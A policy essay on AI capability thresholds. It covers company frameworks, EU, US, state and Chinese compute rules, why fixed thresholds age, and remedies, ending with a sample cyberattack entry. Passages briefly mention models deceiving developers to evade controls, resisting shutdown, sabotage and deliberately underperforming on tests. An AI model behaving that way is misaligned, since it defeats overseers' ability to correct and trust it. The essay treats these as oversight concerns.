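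Twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

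The threshold may have contributed to this, because it calls for these improvements. But Amodei described the delay as proactive, and the policy probably did not require it. The relevant commitment applies only when no competitor is close, and Amodei said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With leads that short, a six-week delay is also a substantial sacrifice. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

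Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a leading company that behaves responsibly pressures others to do the same, through recruitment and customers. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's lead also encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that its example is still woefully inadequate. The events of 2026 fit both views. Two competitors slowed some of their work within four months of each other, but both resumed or planned to resume before any outside body had agreed this was safe.

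### Google DeepMind's framework and the cases compared

Google DeepMind also worries that models can be dangerous before anyone sells them. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its framework and addressed models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down. It already reviewed the argument for a model's safety before publicly launching any model that had reached a relevant threshold. The revision extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its advanced thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models for a similar reason, and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra began while the model was in training.

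The table lists the main occasions on which Anthropic or OpenAI had to judge whether a model was near a threshold.

| Threshold | Evidence | Decision | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic could not show that the risk was low | Applied ASL-3 protections | May 2025 |
| OpenAI: "High" in biology | Models were approaching the threshold | Announced stronger safeguards and more testing | June 2025 |
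| Anthropic: automating an entry-level researcher | Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below it, with growing difficulty | Published a sabotage report, then removed the threshold | February 2026 |
| OpenAI: "Critical" in cybersecurity | Early tests of Astra meant OpenAI could not rule it out | Paused work that did not meet stricter controls | August 2026 |
| OpenAI: "Critical" in cybersecurity | Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Declared the threshold met, judged safeguards sufficient and limited access | September 2026 |
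| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below it | Did not declare the threshold met | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: doubling the pace of AI progress | Expected progress, with METR's estimate of about twice the earlier rate | Declared the threshold met; later announced a training delay that it called proactive | November 2026 |

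## Governments write AI thresholds into law and export rules, 2024 to 2026

In all of these cases a company had written the threshold and judged its own model against it. In 2024 governments began to set legal thresholds as well, and most of them used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. California, New York, the US Commerce Department and China all chose 10²⁶, ten times as many. The threshold determines which developers have safety duties in the EU and the two states, and who needs a licence under the export rules.

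### Europe's presumption

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks.

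A developer whose model is above the threshold may contest the presumption by showing, from what the model can do, that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The threshold therefore determines who has to produce the evidence, a more modest role than that of the computer speed limits of the 1990s.

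Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. It can do so by delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act sets no timetable, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ operations in July 2026. The Commission moved faster on a lower threshold, which indicates whether a model counts as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that this figure rose from 10²² operations in a working paper to 10²³ in the final guidelines of July 2025. Guidelines are easier to change because they are less binding than the Act.

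The dangers themselves appear in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also of July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires them to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Most company frameworks already included the first three in some form. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code appeared, then took part of it back by signing the Code. European officials fixed the risk categories but left each company to define its own risk levels and decide which are acceptable. Judging by the MCTL, the categories will last longer than the levels.

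### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

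All these developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Each company chooses its own capability thresholds, but its framework must explain which ones it uses. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they handle such risks.

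California defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both figures are far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so the state expects OpenAI to plan for much smaller disasters than the company had set out to track.

A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises binding, which gives the company a reason to promise less. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company in that class. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework would have met this requirement, since the company explained the changes at length.

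An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits and set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the later law as narrower, with lighter duties that satisfied some critics but not all.

Only the California Legislature can change the 10²⁶ figure. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), but legislators can ignore the advice. Congress caused a similar delay in the 1990s by writing its measure of computer speed into a statute. The Legislature acknowledged part of the problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day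 pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The two laws require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

The main difference is that New York creates an office within its Department of Financial Services with the power to write detailed rules. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects the department to seek a leading role in AI, as it did in cybersecurity. The office could respond to a new danger much faster than a legislature, but the extent of its power to tell developers where to set their thresholds is untested. New York's definition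 of a safety incident also covers some deception by models, which capability thresholds mostly miss. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls meets the definition if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The federal government could challenge both laws. President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

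### The American control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also put the weights of the most advanced models on the export control list for the first time. An exporter would need a licence for the weights of a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception for most destinations.

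Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how the rule exempted all open-weight models, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As open models improved, the rule would cover fewer closed models without anyone amending it. The old computer limits followed the same reasoning. But a single powerful open release, by any company, would also have freed every weaker closed model from control.

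The rule was never enforced, so nobody found out how well it worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Industry and allied governments had protested against it. A year later, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the department should have submitted its decision not to enforce it to Congress. The 10²⁶ threshold stayed in the regulations for 22 months, until the department formally removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

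The November rule set no new threshold for weights, but it introduced one for hardware. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The limit applies to the total across linked data centres, so the department has at least tried to close the gap that clusters left in the old computer limits.

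### An order that used no threshold

The Commerce Department restricted two AI models in 2026 without using a compute threshold. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to DW, the department acted after identifying vulnerabilities that might allow people to misuse the models.

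The control on weights above 10²⁶ was still in the regulations that day, but the department relied on two other provisions. One covers military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China. A Harvard Law Review blog post called this odd, since the order applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The other was section 1758, the 2018 provision on "emerging technologies", a term the department had struggled to define.

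The order also departed from the department's earlier position on what counts as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that officials had long held that a foreigner who used software on an American server without downloading it had not received an export. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). By then the department had lifted the order, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

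A published threshold would have given Anthropic notice and given a court or an auditor something to check, and the letter did neither. But the officials were reacting to a specific weakness in specific models that no count of training operations would have revealed. The episode is good evidence that the department did not find its own compute threshold useful when it was worried about a model, though one hurried decision cannot show that it would also have left a better threshold unused.

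### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their catalogue of export controls. Twenty-three of them concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministries would ban some exports and require a licence for others.

The draft contains far more numbers than any American or European rule. The details come from 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine 南风窗. The core technology of a large model needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

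- at least 10²⁶ operations in training
- at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

One trigger for agents, which carry out tasks on their own, is the ability to split a job into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in planning and 90% success in the steps. Another is the ability to choose correctly among 200 outside tools at least 90% of the time. These figures look much more exact than "significant" help to a novice, but whether an agent meets them depends on the test. An agent might complete 95% of easy steps and 60% of hard ones, and an exporter who wants to stay below the threshold would prefer to test it on the hard ones.

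The top-ten condition cannot become outdated, because there will always be ten models at the top. For the same reason, it is not tied to any particular level of danger. If the best 50 models could all help someone make a weapon, the condition would cover only ten of them.

That is less of a fault in a list meant mainly to keep valuable technology at home. 荣 traces the controls partly to Manus, an agent developed in China. The company behind it moved to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta, but the Chinese government blocked the deal. A few entries do concern danger, such as the proposed ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code.

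The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. It also excludes access through programming interfaces but covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. Of the three Chinese models that exceed two trillion parameters, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have open versions, which are exempt, while ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the open-source exemption does not cover it. The exemption makes sense for a government guarding an asset, since it cannot recall what anyone can already download, but a government worried about misuse would be most concerned about those open models.

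Chinese companies had a chance to influence the draft. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reported that the commerce ministry had consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' ability to download model weights. Some in the industry reportedly warned that tighter controls would make it harder to compete abroad. The exemption for published models suits these companies, but it is weak evidence of regulatory capture because the ministry had its own reasons to want Chinese models used around the world.

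The list already has some legal effect. Until the final version comes into force, anyone who wants to export a listed technology must register first. The Commerce Department imposed no such requirement when it published its 14 categories in 2018, and companies could simply choose whether to comment.

| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | 10²⁵ operations; four risks to assess | Companies set their own risk levels | The Commission, when necessary |
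| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties; the size of a catastrophe | Companies set capability thresholds and tests | The legislature, after yearly advice |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | The same, with detailed rules from a state office | The legislature |
| US rule on weights | 10²⁶ operations, closed models only | Officials decide on licences | The Commerce Department, which removed it in November 2026 |
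| China's draft | 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten place | Officials decide on licences | Two ministries, which last revised the catalogue in July 2025 |

### Why a compute line ages

If training becomes more efficient by a factor of *g* each year, a model that first needed *C*₀ operations will need, after *t* years,

*C* = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It has not published the training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for every parameter in use and every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

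6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and about a sixth of GPT-4's. Yet DeepSeek-V3 scored about 87% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 86% for GPT-4, according to their developers. One exam is a crude comparison, but DeepSeek-V3 was also at least as good as GPT-4 at mathematics and programming.

A sixfold reduction in computation over 21 months is close to a threefold reduction every year, the rate in Anthropic's example of normal progress. If that rate has continued, a developer could match the original GPT-4 in December 2026 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of the European threshold. At the same rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 2.5 × 10²⁵ by the time New York's law takes effect.

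Parameter counts have the same weakness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, a fifth below the Chinese threshold, but 荣 places it among the world's ten best models.

The largest developers keep using more computation to train their models. A company that trained a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2023 and tripled the amount each year would have used 2.7 × 10²⁶ in 2026. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, and misses more and more small models that can do what the first listed models could. The Commission could raise the threshold to exclude models behind the frontier, but it would then miss even more of the capable small ones.

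### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept all this, but reply that compute is meant only as a first filter, easy to measure and known before training starts. European developers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or they expect it to. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that this can happen while they are still planning the training, because they must reserve chips in advance.

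This is a strong argument for using compute to find new dangers, which are likely to appear first in the largest models, but a weaker one for dangers that are already known. If training efficiency triples each year, an ability that first appears at 10²⁶ operations will take only 10²⁵ about two years later, which puts it within reach of many more developers. Nobody has to examine their models if they fall below the compute threshold.

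The Commission can designate such a model if it or its scientific panel notices the model in time. California has no equivalent power, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside SB 53, whatever it can do, until the legislature changes the definition.

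## Which remedies fit dangerous capability lists, and what they cost

Regular revision would fix much of what is wrong with compute thresholds. The older lists' other failures need different remedies. Some of those failures are less of a threat to AI thresholds than they were to the Pentagon, because the two kinds of list differ.

AI developers set few thresholds. OpenAI tracks three categories with two thresholds each, whereas the MCTL had more than 500 datasheets. A developer can therefore afford to spend far more on each entry than the Pentagon's $8,000 a year. Omissions also matter more, because a danger left off a list of three has no neighbouring entry that might happen to cover it.

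An AI developer can test directly whether a model has a listed capability. The Pentagon had to guess what a rival army would do with a better laser, but OpenAI could have Astra attack a browser and see whether it broke in. This advantage is much smaller in biology.

AI developers usually write the thresholds that bind them. Licensing officials could ignore the MCTL because other people had written it, but a developer can hardly overlook its own policy. However, it can also loosen that policy without having to persuade anyone else, even under California's law.

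| Failure of the older lists | Threat to AI thresholds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague definition | About the same | One named user per entry, a test that different observers would score alike, and a separate place for risks nobody can measure |
| Capture | Greater, because developers write their own thresholds | Published reasons for every addition and removal |
| Weak review | About the same | Outside reviewers who state their expertise and have to answer |
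| Staleness | Greater for numbers and tests, smaller for descriptions of harm | Expiry dates and protected funding |
| No attached decision | Smaller | One named decision per entry |

### Vague definitions

An entry is easier to make precise if its author knows who will use it. The MCTL's readers had incompatible needs, since licensing officials needed exact values and the Defense Security Service needed only headings. An AI threshold written for the person who approves releases can leave out whatever that person does not need.

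The US list of select agents and toxins names the pathogens and poisons that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. Its entries are definite enough that a laboratory knows whether it holds one, such as Ebola virus. If it does, it must register, accept inspections and have its staff pass FBI background checks. In *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) report that by 2016, when roughly 300 organisations were registered, the programme that enforces the list had suspended or revoked the registrations of about 10. They conclude that the programme has probably made laboratories safer. Their conclusion is reasonable, although part of their evidence comes from interviews with three former officials of an agency that runs the programme.

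AI abilities don't divide into distinct kinds the way animals divide into species, so a threshold has to be defined by a test rather than a name. Pistillo proposes replacing broad thresholds with "precursory capabilities", smaller abilities that a model would need before it became dangerous, and having standards bodies define them for the whole industry. For a cyberattack, these might be finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it and moving through a network unnoticed. Observers are more likely to agree on whether a model can do each of these than on whether it gives "significant" help.

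But a precise list leaves out whatever its authors cannot specify. Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that the select agents list covers known pathogens but not those that someone might engineer, which they consider the largest catastrophic risk in biology. *Beyond biosecurity by taxonomic lists* reports that in a 2009 survey, more than two-thirds of the life scientists who thought their own work had dual-use potential would have fallen outside a policy limited to listed pathogens. Casadevall and Relman argue in *Microbial threat lists* that such lists may even leave society more vulnerable to biological attack if the rules discourage research on vaccines and treatments.

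### A place for risks nobody can measure yet

A committee of the National Academies faced this problem when it studied whether regulators could classify pathogens by their genes. It concluded that an accurate oversight system based on prediction was not feasible. It suggested adding a "yellow flag" system to mark worrying gene sequences and offer guidance about them. Because the flags would have no legal force, the people maintaining them could change them faster than regulators could change a regulation.

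Canada goes further by combining strict rules for a list of dangerous pathogens with a licence requirement for potentially dangerous research on unlisted ones, including engineered pathogens. To get the licence, a laboratory must assess its project's risks and plan how to control them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think this is better than the American system, though still far from perfect. In the United States, a report published by the federal health department's preparedness office (ASPR, 2015) recommended exploring a risk-based approach. Eight years later, Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that the government had not put such proposals into effect. They could not establish why, but suggest that inspectors may have lacked the expertise to assess risks case by case.

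An AI developer could keep a watch list for dangers such as deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI's research categories are already close to this. The risk is that nobody will read a list that has no consequences, as happened with the MCTL's companion list of emerging technologies. Each entry therefore needs an owner, a review date, and a statement of what finding would turn it into a threshold.

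A developer can also use a watch list to set aside a threshold that has become inconvenient. OpenAI moved independent replication into its research categories just as a new benchmark suggested that models could nearly do it. Developers should have to treat such a move as a removal and justify it.

### Capture

Published reasons make capture easier to detect, as a change to the select agents list illustrates. In December 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. Judged by the public comments alone, the removal looks like capture, because all 37 supported it and some came from registered laboratories and livestock associations that stood to gain.

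The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) also gives HHS's reasons: few patients die, the bacteria rarely spread between people, and treatments exist. Congress had told HHS to consider such criteria, and microbiologists can check the facts. HHS had also proposed moving the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of the highest security tier, but it kept them there after the comment period. A regulator that publishes a draft will therefore sometimes drop a relaxation it had planned.

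AI developers have been less consistent about explaining their changes. OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed to meet, and Anthropic gave no reason for dropping its reference to cyber operations. California's law lets large developers give their reasons up to 30 days after a change. Sixty days' notice before a change would give outsiders time to object while the old threshold still applied.

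The Pentagon planned something similar for the MCTL in 2010. According to GAO, the plan would have let users see every change to a section, the reason for it and the earlier versions. The programme ran short of money before it could carry out much of the plan, so nobody knows whether it would have helped.

Publishing reasons does not stop a company from loosening its commitments, as Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite showed. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them. They compare AI with food and medicine, where manufacturers are not allowed to be the only judges of safety. They would not count an industry forum as independent if leading developers provided nearly all its funding.

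Outsiders lack some of the knowledge needed to set thresholds, since only the company can freely test an unreleased model. A sensible arrangement would be for a public body to decide how much harm is tolerable and for the company to propose a test for it. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide what level of risk is acceptable. This would be slower, because a public body that has to consult widely will take months over a decision that a company could make in a week.

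### Weak review

A reviewer's signature means little unless readers know what the reviewer read and understood. The Pentagon counted silence on the MCTL's drafts as agreement. On a better form, each reviewer would state their field, list the evidence they saw and choose between "agree", "disagree" and "not able to judge". If a reviewer does not reply, the existing safeguards should stay in place.

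METR came close to this in its assessment of Anthropic. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see which conclusions they have to take on trust. Its work also shows the limits of the remedy, since better reviewers will not produce a clear answer from ambiguous evidence. METR reported that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about it.

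Who chooses the reviewers matters too. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *A Vision for the Future* explains that the pilot project's members decided against a closed body that would elect its own members because they feared groupthink and expected people already in it to protect their own funding and position. They preferred a director who could call on whoever suited a particular problem.

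Another option is to use government inspectors, as the select agents programme does. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that these inspectors mostly have adequate expertise, although outside specialists could help them keep up with new research. They warn that this inspection model would be hard to copy for AI because governments have struggled to hire AI specialists.

The practical objection is that if silence never counts as agreement, one busy professor could hold up a useful product for months. The rules could let the developer replace a reviewer who has not answered within 30 days, provided the replacement also meets the published standard of expertise, though the developer would still bear the cost of the wait.

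### The arithmetic of staleness

Suppose that a capability doubles every *d* months and that somebody reviews a numerical limit every *T* months. By the end of each period, the limit can fall behind by a factor of

gap = 2^(*T*/*d*)

If a technology doubles every 24 months, roughly the traditional pace for computer chips, the gap reaches a factor of 2^(48/24), or 4, over the MCTL's original four-year cycle.

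The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the number of hours a human expert would need for a task that a model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, in the original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Progress is probably faster now, judging by METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the last two rows of the table use half that doubling time as an illustration.

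| Doubling time | Time between reviews | Gap by the next review |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 4 years | 4 |
| 7 months | 1 year | 3.3 |
| 3.5 months | 1 year | 10.8 |
| 3.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 |

At the long-run rate, reviewing an AI limit every year works only slightly better than reviewing a chip limit every four years. Keeping the gap to a factor of two requires a review once per doubling time, or every seven months at the long-run rate and every three and a half months at the faster one.

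Long reviews make the gap larger. If the new limit takes effect *L* months after the review begins, the gap grows to

gap = 2^((*T* + *L*)/*d*)

A yearly AI review that takes six months to produce a new limit has a gap of 2^(18/7), or about 6, even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months.

These figures are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, so the yearly gap of 3.3 would stay between 2.9 and 3.7. The horizons were much less certain, and one kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer can therefore use the trend to decide how often to review a threshold, but should not define the threshold as a particular time horizon.

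Equal multiples are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship was steadier above half an hour, so the formula should work better for current models than for those of a few years ago.

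Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on real research work at OpenAI and Google, looking at the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and task length at OpenAI was growing more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If this is right, less frequent reviews would be enough for a threshold about automating research. The finding is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because breaking into a computer has a clear measure of success and so resembles a benchmark task more than most office work does.

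The formula applies best to limits stated as numbers, such as training compute or a pass mark. The tests behind other thresholds also go out of date. METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

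### Whether a legal duty kept the select agents list current

A 2002 law requires HHS and the Department of Agriculture to review and republish their parts of the select agents list at least every two years. People often propose this kind of rule for AI thresholds, but it did not keep the list current.

HHS asked for comments on possible changes to the select agent list on 17 March 2020. Of the 335 replies, 325 supported removing at least one species of *Brucella* and only two opposed it. An advisory committee considered the replies at seven meetings, the last in December 2020, but HHS did not formally propose the removal until January 2024. It took effect on 16 January 2025, along with the removal of two other agents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). Despite nearly unanimous support, the change took four years and ten months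 from the request for comments. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains some of the delay, but the advisory committee finished its meetings during the pandemic's first year.

The departments could miss the two-year interval by so much partly because of how they counted it. The Department of Agriculture noted in its companion rule in the Federal Register (2024) that it had begun the review within two years of completing the previous one. A review can last indefinitely if only its start has a deadline.

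Revisions to the select agent list were almost as slow in the previous decade. Occupational Health & Safety's *HHS Seeks Comments on Bioterror Select Agents List* (July 2010) reported that a review had begun, and the revised rules came out 27 months later, in October 2012. According to the encyclopaedia article *Select Agent Program*, that revision added the SARS coronavirus, which had caused an international outbreak in 2003.

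Pathogens change slowly, so most of the harm was to research. Commenters told HHS that the rules had discouraged people from entering the *Brucella* field and had held back better tests and vaccines. The Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health agency agreed that removing the barriers would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics" (APHIS 2024). A delay of 58 months would do far more damage to a numerical AI limit. If the measured capability doubled every seven months, it would grow more than 300-fold in that time.

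The select agents list has at least survived. Congress also ordered the Pentagon to maintain the MCTL, but the Pentagon stopped. The select agents list probably lasted because hundreds of laboratories cannot legally work without consulting it, so its keepers hear complaints when an entry is wrong. A legal duty to maintain a list seems to keep it going if people have to use it, but does not make its keepers update it promptly.

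### Expiry dates and protected funding

An expiry date puts more pressure on a reviewer than a duty to review does, because letting it pass has a consequence. But it works only if that consequence is bad for the person who can prevent it. The national critical technologies reports ended when the duty to write them expired, and presidents kept the Export Administration Act's rules in force after the act lapsed, so neither deadline produced a better list.

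For an AI threshold, expiry should make the rules stricter. If a developer has not renewed an entry by its expiry date, the entry's safeguards would apply to every new frontier model until the developer renews it. This would give a company that wants to sell its model without those safeguards a reason to finish the review on time. No company framework or law adopted so far works this way, so the case for it rests on incentives rather than experience. It could also be unfair if a government laboratory is late with its tests, because the developer and its customers would face restrictions that may be unnecessary. Allowing a single short extension for delays outside the developer's control would limit this problem.

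Frequent reviews need funding every year. A developer that reviews four thresholds every seven months does about seven reviews a year. METR says one of its evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, so testing on that scale would take roughly 7 to 14 weeks a year, or twice that at the faster rate of progress. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford this. For the MCTL's 500 datasheets, the same schedule would have required more than 850 reviews a year.

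Outside reviewers are in a weaker position because someone else can cut their budget. NNCTA gives the example of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress closed it in 1995. People thought its reports were good and useful, but too few members and committees depended on them. Congress has kept its budget office and GAO, which work on federal spending, a subject members always care about. The MCTL's managers also lost their funding when no powerful user objected.

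Protecting the funding therefore depends mostly on having a user who relies on the work. A government could also charge developers a fee for each model above a certain size and use the money to pay reviewers whom the developers do not choose. That would protect the budget from annual political bargaining, but reviewers paid this way might hesitate to recommend that companies train fewer such models.

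### A decision for every entry, and one worked example

AI frameworks usually attach a consequence to each entry, but the consequence is sometimes only a recommendation or another report. The following hypothetical entry for cyberattacks combines the remedies. Its threshold is adapted from one Google used in 2025, which according to Newman and colleagues concerned models that could cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold.

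| Part | Sample entry, adopted 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model cuts the cost of building a working attack on well-protected software to a tenth or less |
| Owner | The developer's head of security, by name |
| Decision | Who outside the company may use the model with tools |
| Test | Skilled teams try to exploit 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ends. For each flaw, one team uses the model and a similar team uses only a saved set of tools from 1 January 2027. Testers compare the median costs. |
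| Early warning | Costs fall to a fifth or less, or the test gives no clear result |
| Safeguard at the early warning | Monitoring of all use with tools, and outside review within 30 days |
| Safeguard at the threshold | The same, plus access for verified users only and stricter protection of the weights |
| Reviewers | Three outsiders who publish their expertise and verdicts. No reply does not count as agreement. |
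| Review date | 1 July 2027. If nobody has renewed the entry by then, the threshold safeguards apply to every new frontier model. |
| Removal rule | The owner publishes the reasons 60 days ahead, and at least two reviewers agree in writing that the capability no longer makes severe attacks much cheaper. A rival's release is not a sufficient reason. |

Suppose the median attack costs $20,000 in labour and computing with the saved tools and $3,000 with the new model. The ratio is 0.15, so the model has crossed the early-warning level but not the threshold. If a later model lowers the cost to $1,800, the ratio is 0.09 and the stricter safeguards apply.

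The early warning gives the developer time to prepare. In 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google's early-warning level for cyber capabilities, the company reported that a later version might reach the full threshold within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where to set the threshold and how to respond. The sample entry addresses only part of that complaint, because the developer still proposes the threshold.

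At these prices, one round of tests costs 20 × ($20,000 + $3,000), or $460,000, plus the reviewers' time. Two rounds a year would cost $920,000, which is less than the MCTL's budget after the 2012 cuts. The developer has to repeat the whole comparison with newer flaws each round, because the next model's training data may include solutions to the old ones.

The factor of ten is a judgment call, and the test measures only part of an attack. A model might be poor at exploiting flaws but very good at tricking employees into giving up passwords. The comparison also uses skilled teams, so it would understate how much the model helps a novice who could not otherwise have built the attack at all. The developer's watch list should cover those gaps. The entry's advantage is that anyone who thinks the number is wrong can argue for a different one, which is harder to do with a vague word like "significant".

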